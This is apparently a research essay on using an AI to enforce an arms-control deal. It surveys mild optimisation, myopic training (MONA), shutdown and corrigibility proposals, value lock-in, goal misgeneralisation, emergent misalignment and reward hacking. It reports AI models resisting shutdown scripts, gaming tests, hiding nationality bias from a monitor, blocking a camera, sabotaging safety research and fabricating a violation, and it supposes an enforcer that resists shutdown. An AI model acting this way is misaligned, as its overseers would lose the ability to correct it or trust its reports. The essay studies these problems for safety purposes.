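Marklund and colleagues analyse a softer limit, similar to one developers already use to train language models. Their agent maximises λ times its expected score minus a penalty for departing from a base policy. They prove that even a score with very little information about the designers' wishes can improve on the base for some value of λ, provided some of the base policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too much optimisation causes a catastrophe. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the right λ.

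This rule multiplies each plan's base probability by e raised to the power of λ times its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is 5, disarmament's 0.049 advantage in score makes it only about 28 percent more likely, relative to monitoring, than it was for the inspectors. With this setting, the enforcer would almost never disarm anyone. But it would favour a careful plan that scores 0.95 over a sloppy one that scores 0.90 by about the same small factor, so it would be hardly any better than the inspectors it imitates.

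### Penalising side effects

A and B could instead let the enforcer consider any plan but penalise it for how much it changes the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures change by which states can still be reached and how quickly. The reachability of a state is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the state and γ is a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if no policy can reach the state. Suppose each step is a year and γ is 0.9. A missile factory that already exists has a reachability of 1. If the enforcer destroys it and A needs five years to rebuild it, its reachability falls to 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The penalty depends on the average loss of reachability across states, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

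Attainable utility preservation, which Turner helped develop, penalizes an agent for actions that change its ability to achieve a set of other goals. The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, so an enforcer would be penalized for acquiring new weapons or computers.

Suppose the enforcer maximises the probability of future compliance minus w times its impact. If monitoring has an impact of 0.01 and disarmament 0.9, the enforcer prefers monitoring when w is more than about 0.055. But it must also be willing to punish. If punishing A for a breach raises the probability of future compliance by 0.3 and has an impact of 0.4, the enforcer will do it only if w is below 0.75. That leaves a wide range of workable values for w, but A could narrow it by making punishment more destructive, for example by building its missile factories next to power stations.

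Choosing a baseline is harder, because deterrence is itself a large effect and the one that A and B want. If the baseline is the world on the day they signed, the enforcer is penalized for every later change, including those A and B make for their own reasons, so it might stop A from closing an old base. If the baseline is a world without the enforcer, in which each side would have built 300 missiles, then holding each to 100 counts as an enormous impact. The enforcer could lower its penalty by helping each side build the other 200 once the agreement expired.

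A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so deterrence that already exists becomes part of the baseline. But when A builds its 101st missile, doing nothing means letting A keep it, so the enforcer incurs an impact penalty for responding when A and B need it to respond.

The most suitable baseline may be a world in which both sides keep the deal and the enforcer only watches. Successful deterrence would stay close to this baseline, whereas disarming both countries would be far from it. A and B would have to exempt the agreed punishment for a breach, as well as any loss of either side's ability to have more than a hundred missiles, because making that hard is the enforcer's job. Both exemptions are short enough to write down. But the enforcer would have to estimate what A and B would have done in the baseline world, which never existed, and either side could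 dispute its estimate.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks low impact above the task. The proposed agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to its off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and earning a limited reward for its task. Nayebi proves that the probability of violating a safety requirement stays bounded even if the agent learns each goal only approximately. For an enforcer, this order would mean that no improvement in compliance could justify even a slightly larger impact. If punishing A counted as impact, the threat of punishment would do little to deter A.

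### Looking only one step ahead

Disarming two countries takes preparation, and an enforcer that cared only about the immediate reward for its current action would have no reason to prepare. Researchers call such an agent *myopic*. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent they call "unambitious", which works with a human operator in a sealed room and cares only about its reward in the current episode. The episode ends if the operator opens the door, so the agent can't increase that reward by changing the outside world. This design might suit a system that answers questions, but an enforcer would have to do nearly all of its work outside the room.

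Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that still allows some foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over all later steps. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it learns to maximise only

r_I + r_A

for the current step. Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what the action actually led to. The system can still follow long plans, but it learns only those whose steps seem useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now.

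MONA was compared with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs could pass. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

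In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model with ordinary training described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality had no effect on the decision.

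The third task was a simple grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole monitored by a camera. The episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and then pushed both into the hole to score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

The results depended heavily on how the overseer formed its judgement. In the loan task, the coded summaries came back when approval was based on letting a frozen model finish the job and scoring its decision. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The language-model tasks had two steps each, so they are weak evidence about an enforcer that works for decades. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and today's risks are limited.

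If A and B rewarded the enforcer for each breach it punished, it would have a reason to provoke breaches. Myopia would remove that reason, because provoking a breach that it might punish next month would earn it nothing today. It could still carry out a threat, as long as punishing the offender earned enough approval at the time.

But this enforcer wouldn't protect its ability to carry out threats later. It has no reason of its own to repair a satellite this year so that it can catch A next year, or to object while A gradually disables its weapons. Overseers would have to approve each of these precautions. If A is one of the overseers, it can withhold its approval, and it can also refuse to approve its own punishment. The parties could fix the approval rules when they sign the deal, but the enforcer would then prepare only for the dangers they had foreseen.

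It would also miss good strategies that its overseers didn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled leading players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. An enforcer with the same restriction would be at a disadvantage if A's own AI systems found a new way to hide missiles.

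### A judge that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 a type of system called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world. A and B could ask such a system how likely it is that a breach has occurred, and let a fixed mechanism apply the penalty. For example, a smart contract could destroy A's deposit when the probability passes an agreed threshold.

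Suppose that with a threshold of 95 percent, the mechanism penalises 70 percent of breaches and 1 percent of honest parties. If q is now the rate of false penalties, the earlier formula, (p − q)F ≥ 2, gives a minimum F of about 2.9. If A and B lower the threshold to 50 percent, the mechanism might penalise 90 percent of breaches and 15 percent of honest parties, so F could fall to about 2.7. But a party that kept the deal would then lose about 0.4 on average to false penalties, instead of 0.03. A and B could make this trade-off openly before they signed, which they couldn't easily do with an enforcer that decides for itself when to act.

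The parties should ask the judge only about the past. If they asked whether A will break the deal next year, the answer could change what happens. If the judge put the chance at 80 percent, B might build more missiles first, and A would then build more too.

The judge would still have some power. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) argues that work on aligning an agent's goals overlooks the power it has when it selects among options. If the judge chose which ten of A's 200 military sites to inspect, it could affect whether A was caught without imposing a penalty. A and B could remove that power by drawing the sites at random or letting each side choose which of the other's sites to inspect. It would be harder to take away the judge's power to decide whether training rounds count as missiles, because someone has to decide that.

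The fixed mechanism still can't stop A if A decides winning a war is worth more than its deposit. The other limits have small drawbacks when A and B are only mildly tempted to cheat, but much larger ones when either is determined to.

| Limit | What it helps prevent | What it costs in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| One-year term and fixed budget | Drift over decades, and drastic action for a small gain | Gaps between terms, decoys that exhaust the budget, and a chance for either side to refuse renewal |
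| Satisficing | Endless extra precautions | No protection against drastic plans when ordinary methods fall short of the target |
| Quantilizer | Actions that people would almost never take | Weak punishment if people rarely punish, and a guarantee that wears out over many decisions |
| Impact penalty | Large changes outside the task | Reluctance to punish, which a party can exploit by making punishment more destructive |
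| Myopia with approval | Long plans that overseers don't understand | No preparation for threats that overseers fail to foresee |
| Judge with a fixed mechanism | Plans by the judge to gain power | No force beyond what the mechanism already controls |

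## Who could stop, change or release the enforcer?

If A can switch the enforcer off alone, A can breach the deal and stop the enforcer before it imposes the penalty, so the enforcer doesn't bind A. If nobody can switch it off, nobody can correct it when it mistakes decoys for missiles, and A and B can't end a deal they both regret. They have to choose who can switch it off, and they need an enforcer that won't resist being switched off.

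### Five ways to hold the key

A and B could each have a key that works alone, require both keys together, or give a key to an outsider. They could also set a date on which the enforcer stops for good, or stops unless both renew it.

| Arrangement | A has breached | Both want out | The enforcer is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party's key | A stops the enforcer and escapes the penalty | Either side stops it at once | Either side stops it at once |
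| Both keys together | B refuses, so enforcement continues | They stop it at once | They stop it only if the fault hurts both |
| A third party's key | A tries to bribe or threaten the holder | They need the holder's consent | The holder stops it after recognising the fault |
| Automatic expiry | Enforcement continues until the date | They wait for the date | The fault lasts until the date |
| Renewal by consent | Enforcement continues until A refuses to renew | They let it lapse | Either side lets it lapse at the next renewal |

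Even if A can stop the enforcer with its own key alone, B has some protection against cheating, because B will notice that the enforcer has stopped and may have time to respond. A and B could add a notice period, during which the enforcer keeps working. The period has to be long enough for B to prepare for the end of the deal, and short enough for both sides to survive a faulty enforcer until the period ends. If B needs six months to prepare and a faulty enforcer could start a war within a week, no notice period can meet both requirements.

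Requiring both keys stops a cheat from escaping enforcement, but it works badly when a fault favours one side. Suppose the enforcer mistakes B's decoys for missiles and fines B 3 a year. B then gets 0 from the deal, while A still gets 3. A repair would cost A nothing, but A can charge B nearly 3 a year for agreeing to it. If the fault hides A's own breaches, A won't mention it. Before they sign, A and B could agree on a test, such as counting the missiles in a thousand satellite photographs with known counts, and let either key work alone if the enforcer fails it, though the test would catch only the kinds of fault they had thought of.

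An outsider holding the key might judge faults more fairly, but A would offer a bribe of up to 3 to escape a penalty of 3, and a small state might not dare to refuse a great power. Sharing the key among several states would have the same weakness as a panel of oracles, since A would need to bribe only a majority. The outsider could also refuse to release A and B when both want out, so A's and B's keys, used together, should also be able to release them.

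A fixed end date doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But if the enforcer needs three months to prove a breach and impose the penalty, it can't deter breaches in the last three months of a one-year term. Letting it stay on to finish open cases would fix this, but it could then prolong its own operation by opening new ones. If renewal requires every party's consent, any one party can end enforcement by refusing, as it could with a single-party key, but only when the term expires.

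The least bad choice may be a combination in which both keys together work at any time, either key works alone after a failed test, and the arrangement expires after a few years. If a fault favours A and the test misses it, B still has to wait for the expiry date.

### Getting the enforcer to accept the key

None of this helps if the enforcer stops the key from working. *Human Control* (2023) models the shutdown problem with two decisions by an AI system, one before a person decides whether to shut it down and one after. An enforcer acting to avoid shutdown could convince B beforehand that A was about to attack, so that B withheld its key, or it could ignore the shutdown signal afterward.

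Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the requirements that Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
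- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

The list works best if the programmers agree with each other. If A alone tries to alter the enforcer, helping A would betray B. The enforcer therefore has to be corrigible only to A and B acting together.

Some AI systems have failed the first requirement in simple tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instruction also explained how to comply.

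Thorstad considers this weak evidence that systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, partly because the experimenters had told the models to finish a task and gave no reason for stopping. That seems fair, but an enforcer would also resist shutdown to finish its task, which lasts thirty years.

Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correction to a system's score so that it expects the same score whether it stays on or shuts down. If the enforcer expected 0.95 from staying on and 0.90 from shutting down, adding 0.05 to the score for shutting down would remove its reason to resist. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) objects that such a system behaves as if it were certain that nobody will ever shut it down. It therefore has no reason to preserve its ability to respond to a shutdown command. If A cut the line that carries B's shutdown signal, the enforcer would have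 no reason to repair it.

In the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a machine is uncertain about what people want, so it treats a shutdown request as evidence that shutting down would serve them best. Suppose an enforcer assigns a raid on a suspected missile site an 80 percent chance of having a value of 10 to the parties and a 20 percent chance of having a value of −20. Raiding at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the parties know which case they are in and the enforcer gives them a chance to stop the raid, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. So the enforcer has a reason to keep its off switch working.

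This works only if the machine's goal is to do what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same assumption in its model of shutdown. An enforcer whose only goal is to prevent breaches isn't trying to find out what A and B want, so their request gives it no reason to stop.

Even an enforcer that did aim to serve both parties couldn't learn much from a shutdown request by only one of them. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the enforcer is faulty and a 5 percent chance that A has breached the deal, and A would ask for a shutdown in either case but not otherwise. When A asks, the chance of a fault is 2/7, or about 29 percent. If B also asks, a breach by A is a much less likely explanation.

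### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley proved in 2024 that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and will try to cause its shutdown if it prefers the outcome of being shut down. It will do neither only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and any small improvement to either one would give it a preference.

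Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. He defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

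An agent that chose at random between obeying and resisting would be no use to A and B. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such a simple choice, because whatever it does, it could still receive the signal tomorrow or in ten years. Its actions only make some lengths of operation more likely than others. He argues that the agent won't give up anything to shift these probabilities, just as someone with no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

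Suppose an enforcer's score is the number of breaches it prevents. If it allows a shutdown, it prevents one breach this year and has a 10 percent chance of still running next year, when it would prevent two more. If it resists, it prevents none this year because resisting takes up its time, but it has a 90 percent chance of still running next year. The figures come from Thornley's example about making paperclips.

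| | Allows shutdown | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Score if it stops after this year | 1 | 0 |
| Score if it stops after next year | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting scores 1.8 and allowing it scores 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the scores for each length separately, and allowing shutdown scores higher for both lengths. He calls this *neutrality*.

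Sometimes one action is better for short lives and another for long ones. Thornley covers these cases with a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises

Σ u_l(X_l).

Here u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of action X if the agent's life has length l. The sum runs over all possible lengths and leaves out how likely each one is. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die, but who can still make long-term investments.

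They might also be reckless, as Thornley accepts his agents would be. In one of his examples, an agent steals $2 for its user instead of earning $1, although stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 percent and will probably cost the user another $100. An enforcer might disarm A and B if this prevented more breaches no matter when it was shut down, even if it expected them to switch it off the next day. Thornley replies that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it, but that helps only if they can repair the damage.

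The agent might also build a second machine in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf if certain news arrived. Thornley expects that the resources required would discourage this in most cases, but an enforcer that already ran thousands of machines might be able to do it with little extra effort.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents. An agent collects coins in a small grid, where pressing a button delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid many times but can't remember which lengths it chose before. In run i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

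λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most coins it could collect at that length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long game four times in a row. Its next reward is multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses the long game again and by about 1.23 if it chooses the short one. Since it can't remember its choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

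In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this method to train more capable agents and tested them on grids they had never seen. Their neutrality score runs from 0, if the agent always chooses the same length, to 1, if it splits its choices evenly between two lengths. Conventional agents scored 0 and the new agents scored about 0.75. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored about 0.96 on a multiple-choice version. The new grid agents also collected about 74 percent of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the conventional agents.

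Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 chances to reduce human oversight by influencing an overseer. It took 91 percent of them with conventional training and 47 percent with the new training. The drop is large, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ should have taken none. The model may have learned to choose at random without learning not to give anything up to keep running longer. Cullen and colleagues leave tests of Neutrality+ to future work.

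Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent less useful, because an agent that runs longer can often do more. A neutral agent would press the delay button only half the time, even if pressing it let the agent collect a thousand more coins. A and B might accept this loss more readily than most users, since they don't want their enforcer to care about staying on.

### Would it defend itself against an attack?

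A and B want the enforcer to accept a valid shutdown, but they also want it to fight back if A bombs its computers to breach the deal. Thornley's proposal allows for both, because "shutdown" can be defined as receiving one specific signal. Under that definition, any other damage makes the agent's life worse without changing its length.

He gives the example of a robot that collects rubbish and has to cross a busy road. If it crosses at once, there is a 50 percent chance that a car wrecks it and it earns nothing. Otherwise it earns 1 in each of four steps. If it waits, it loses one step and then earns 1 in each of the other three. The shutdown signal arrives at step five either way. Crossing at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits.

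Suppose the enforcer's shutdown signal is a message signed with both A's and B's keys. If A bombs the enforcer, that doesn't count as a shutdown. It only makes the enforcer worse at preventing breaches, so the enforcer has a reason to shelter its computers and shoot down A's bombers. But suppose the enforcer is faulty, its receiver is broken, and A and B jointly try to cut its power. Cutting the power isn't the agreed signal either, so the enforcer has the same reason to resist them both.

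A would do better to steal B's key or force B's officials to sign, because the enforcer would then receive a valid signal. A neutral enforcer wouldn't use any resources to change when it stops, so it wouldn't use any to prevent this, and B would have to guard its own key. For the same reason, neutrality wouldn't lead the enforcer to repair a broken receiver.

A and B could agree that a signature counts only if its owner gave it freely. But the enforcer would then have to judge which signals were valid, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who acted on a signal it had rejected.

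### Keeping the same goal for decades

Even if the key works, the enforcer's goal might change before anyone thinks to use it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines whether institutions run by AI could keep the same goals for millions of years. Lock-in means that something has become very hard to change. The paper argues only that such stability would be feasible, assuming AI systems that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One of its examples is a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

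Random errors in stored data are the easiest problem to solve, by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at the same point, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent. Several machines can also perform each step of a computation and pass on the most common answer. The copies should be far apart, so that one earthquake or bomb can't destroy them all.

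But a system that processes everything correctly can still change as it learns, and the enforcer has to keep learning because weapons and methods of hiding them will change. If its goal is separate from the rest of its thinking, learning might not change the goal. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI system's values are too, new experiences might occasionally shift them. Finnveden and colleagues think such drift may be extremely rare, but they aren't confident. A goal also depends on concepts, and after ten years of watching armed drones, the enforcer might classify different things as missiles.

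They suggest several precautions:

- **Resets.** The institution often returns its AI systems to a state it has tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it can start fresh copies of the original and tell them only what they need to know.
- **Majority votes.** Several copies with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question independently.
- **Supervision.** Copies that have learned less check the work of those that have learned more.

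If a copy is reset every week and forgets everything, it can't follow a year-long investigation, and A could fool it with the same trick each week. Voting among copies removes random drift, but if A plants false reports and every copy learns from them, all the copies may make the same mistakes.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. In the extreme case, it could forbid research into ideas that might change its values, or halt technological progress. To do this, an enforcer would need power on the scale of Consensus-1, the program that governs whole countries in AI Futures Project's stories, which is far too much power for a program that only enforces a missile limit.

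A stable enforcer would also preserve any mistake in the original deal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. For the missile deal, the approved source would be A and B acting together.

### Binding early or waiting

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes what rivals could gain by committing to an agreement before they know which of them will be stronger. Suppose two rivals each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage that would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. An agreement to split the resources evenly would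 guarantee each of them about 5,000.

If the parties wait, they may lose the chance to make this deal. Once A's chance of winning passes about 92 percent, A would rather gamble than split evenly.

The main argument for waiting is that the parties may not yet understand what they are giving up. A party may later realise that it reasoned poorly, even given what it knew when it signed. Ordinary bad luck is not a reason to wait, because every insurance contract leaves one side worse off in hindsight.

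A mistake does much less harm if both sides want to correct it. Suppose a ten-year deal is worth 3 a year to each party if its terms are good, but with probability w the terms are bad and each party loses 5 a year. Without a deal, each gets 1 a year. If the parties cannot end the deal early, signing is worthwhile only when 3(1 − w) − 5w ≥ 1, so w can be at most 25 percent.

If the parties discover the mistake after a year and use their two keys, a bad deal gives them an average of (−5 + 9)/10 = 0.4 a year. They could then accept a risk w of up to about 77 percent. But if the mistake hurts only B, A won't use its key, and B can again accept a risk of only 25 percent.

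Forethought leans towards allowing some early deals, with safeguards. It is unsure whether great powers could enforce an agreement to share resources, but more hopeful than not. One method it considers is a jointly built military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to the agreement's terms.

Forethought also considers deals that cover only the next twenty years or so, with new negotiations near the end. Its example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after three decades, partly because its signatories could not yet tell what the continent's resources would be worth. But a review, like yearly renewal, favours whichever side has grown stronger. Both sides may also race to improve their bargaining positions as the date approaches, and the original deal could collapse before it expires.

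A and B could instead agree that the deal becomes void if a future AI model, chosen in advance, judges that the deal was badly conceived when they signed it. B could then escape a bad deal without A's consent. But the model would have the same power as a third party with a key, so A and B would need to trust it nearly as much as they trust the enforcer.

Forethought also suggests capping how much anyone can commit, for example at 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. A and B could apply the same idea to weapons. If B ends up trapped in a bad deal, it will be much safer with the hundred missiles it was allowed to keep than if the deal had required both sides to disarm completely.

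## Does training a model for one job give it only that job's goal?

A and B can choose the enforcer's goal carefully and agree on who may switch it off, but they still have to give the program that goal. Developers train modern AI systems by giving them many cases, scoring their responses and adjusting their weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score depends only on what the system does in those cases, so systems with different goals get the same score if they give the same responses.

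Suppose A and B train their enforcer on 10,000 simulated disputes, and human graders who know all the facts check every ruling. By the end, it always penalises the right party. Its goal might be to prevent all breaches, or only those that people can discover. Both goals fit all 10,000 rulings, because the graders knew about every breach. The two goals would lead to different actions if A hid missiles so well that only the enforcer noticed.

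Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. In an early example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to run past obstacles to a coin at the far end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the definition to any kind of machine learning. A system misgeneralises if, in new situations, it keeps the abilities it needs for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different goal.

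A and B could add training cases in which the goals they have thought of would lead to different behavior, such as breaches that simulated officials never discover. But they have to score those cases too, so the training will always be as consistent with the goal of getting a high score as with the goal of preventing breaches.

### Emergent misalignment

The coin-collecting agent learned a single game from scratch. An enforcer that can interpret a treaty would more likely start as a general language model, which A and B would then *fine-tune* (train further) on examples of its job.

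In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

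The rate was 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and in the original tests, neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. So the flawed code alone didn't explain the result, and it seemed to matter whether the answers deceived the user.

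Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. They asked the models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, was trained on secure code, it wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it wrote that the speaker would track the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the twelve open models did in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters (weights).

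This is only partly reassuring for A and B. They need a capable model, and the effect was strongest in the largest ones. All twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of code did worse on the same sentence completions. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the fact that medical advice and the test sentences both concern people's safety. An enforcer's training cases would be about weapons, threats and punishment, so they seem closer to the medical advice than to the code.

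The effect can also depend on details unrelated to ethics. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, in large part because of a difference in response length. The apparent improvement was less dramatic when the researchers removed that difference.

### Why training finds the broad change

It seems odd that a model trained to write bad code would start to behave badly in general when it could learn just that one task. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the model's weights than becoming misaligned on one task, and that the result is more stable, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025).

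A toy calculation shows how a broad change can be easier than a narrow one. Suppose two numbers determine how strict a model is. The number g makes it stricter about everything, and n makes it stricter only about missiles. Its strictness is 2g + n about missiles and 2g about everything else. Both numbers start at 0, and A and B train the model until its strictness about missiles is 10.

They want the model to end with g = 0 and n = 10, but ordinary training changes g and n in whatever direction improves the score fastest. A unit of g improves the score twice as much as a unit of n, so training adds 2 to g for every 1 it adds to n, and stops at g = 4 and n = 2. The model's strictness about everything else has risen to 8, although no training case required this. The broad solution is also closer to the starting point than the narrow one, at a distance of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5, compared with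 10.

A and B could keep g at 0 by penalising any change in how the model handles other subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a similar extra pressure on language models. In the version that Kaczér and colleagues tested, training minimises

task error + λ × D.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but a little further training without it made the misalignment spread. The toy model behaves the same way. If A and B drop the penalty and raise the target from 10 to 12, training adds 0.8 to g and 0.4 to n, so most of the new strictness is general.

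Changing the pace of training may not be enough to find a narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task. They found no strong run that behaved better on broad questions while fitting the training data equally well.

Researchers still disagree about why misalignment spreads beyond the task a model was fine-tuned on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three possible explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous persona that the model already contains, the model may respond to the intentions its training data implies, or the spread may come from the training process itself.

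Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer the question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Models the researchers simply told to act evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment rate by about half.

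If they are right, A and B could predict where a fault in the enforcer's training would do the most damage. Unfortunately, it would be on the questions closest to the training data, which are the ones about silos, inspections and penalties that the enforcer would have to answer every day.

### When a model learns to cheat its score

A and B might reward bad behaviour by mistake when they train the enforcer. If the scoring in reinforcement learning has a flaw, the system may learn to exploit it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, if the simulator can't score blurred satellite photographs, the enforcer may learn to blur the ones that show breaches.

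A late-2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid suggested that such cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour. The researchers trained models on programming tasks with tests they could pass by cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but this no longer seems to lead to wider misbehaviour.

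Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. On a combined measure of misalignment, where higher is worse, the five ordinary runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

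They also tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the others, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. So even if an enforcer says what A and B want to hear about its treaty, they can't assume that those statements predict how further training will change it.

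*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes another replication, done at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models often learned to cheat but didn't consistently become misaligned. Jose and Stastny note that the researchers also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

In one test that resembles an enforcer's work, the model assists a trading firm and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can fabricate the violation. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, two copies of a small model, Olmo 7B, did so in 65 and 39 percent of trials, a statistically significant increase. The model's overall misalignment score is less clear evidence, because a copy trained on tasks without the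 flaws that allowed cheating also became somewhat more misaligned.

Inoculation prompting wouldn't be enough for A and B, because an enforcer that cheats to raise its score is useless even if it behaves well otherwise. They would have to find and repair the flaws in their simulator. Jose and Stastny saw no comparable rise in misalignment when they trained the same model on a version of the tasks that it couldn't cheat on.

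### Ways to keep training narrow

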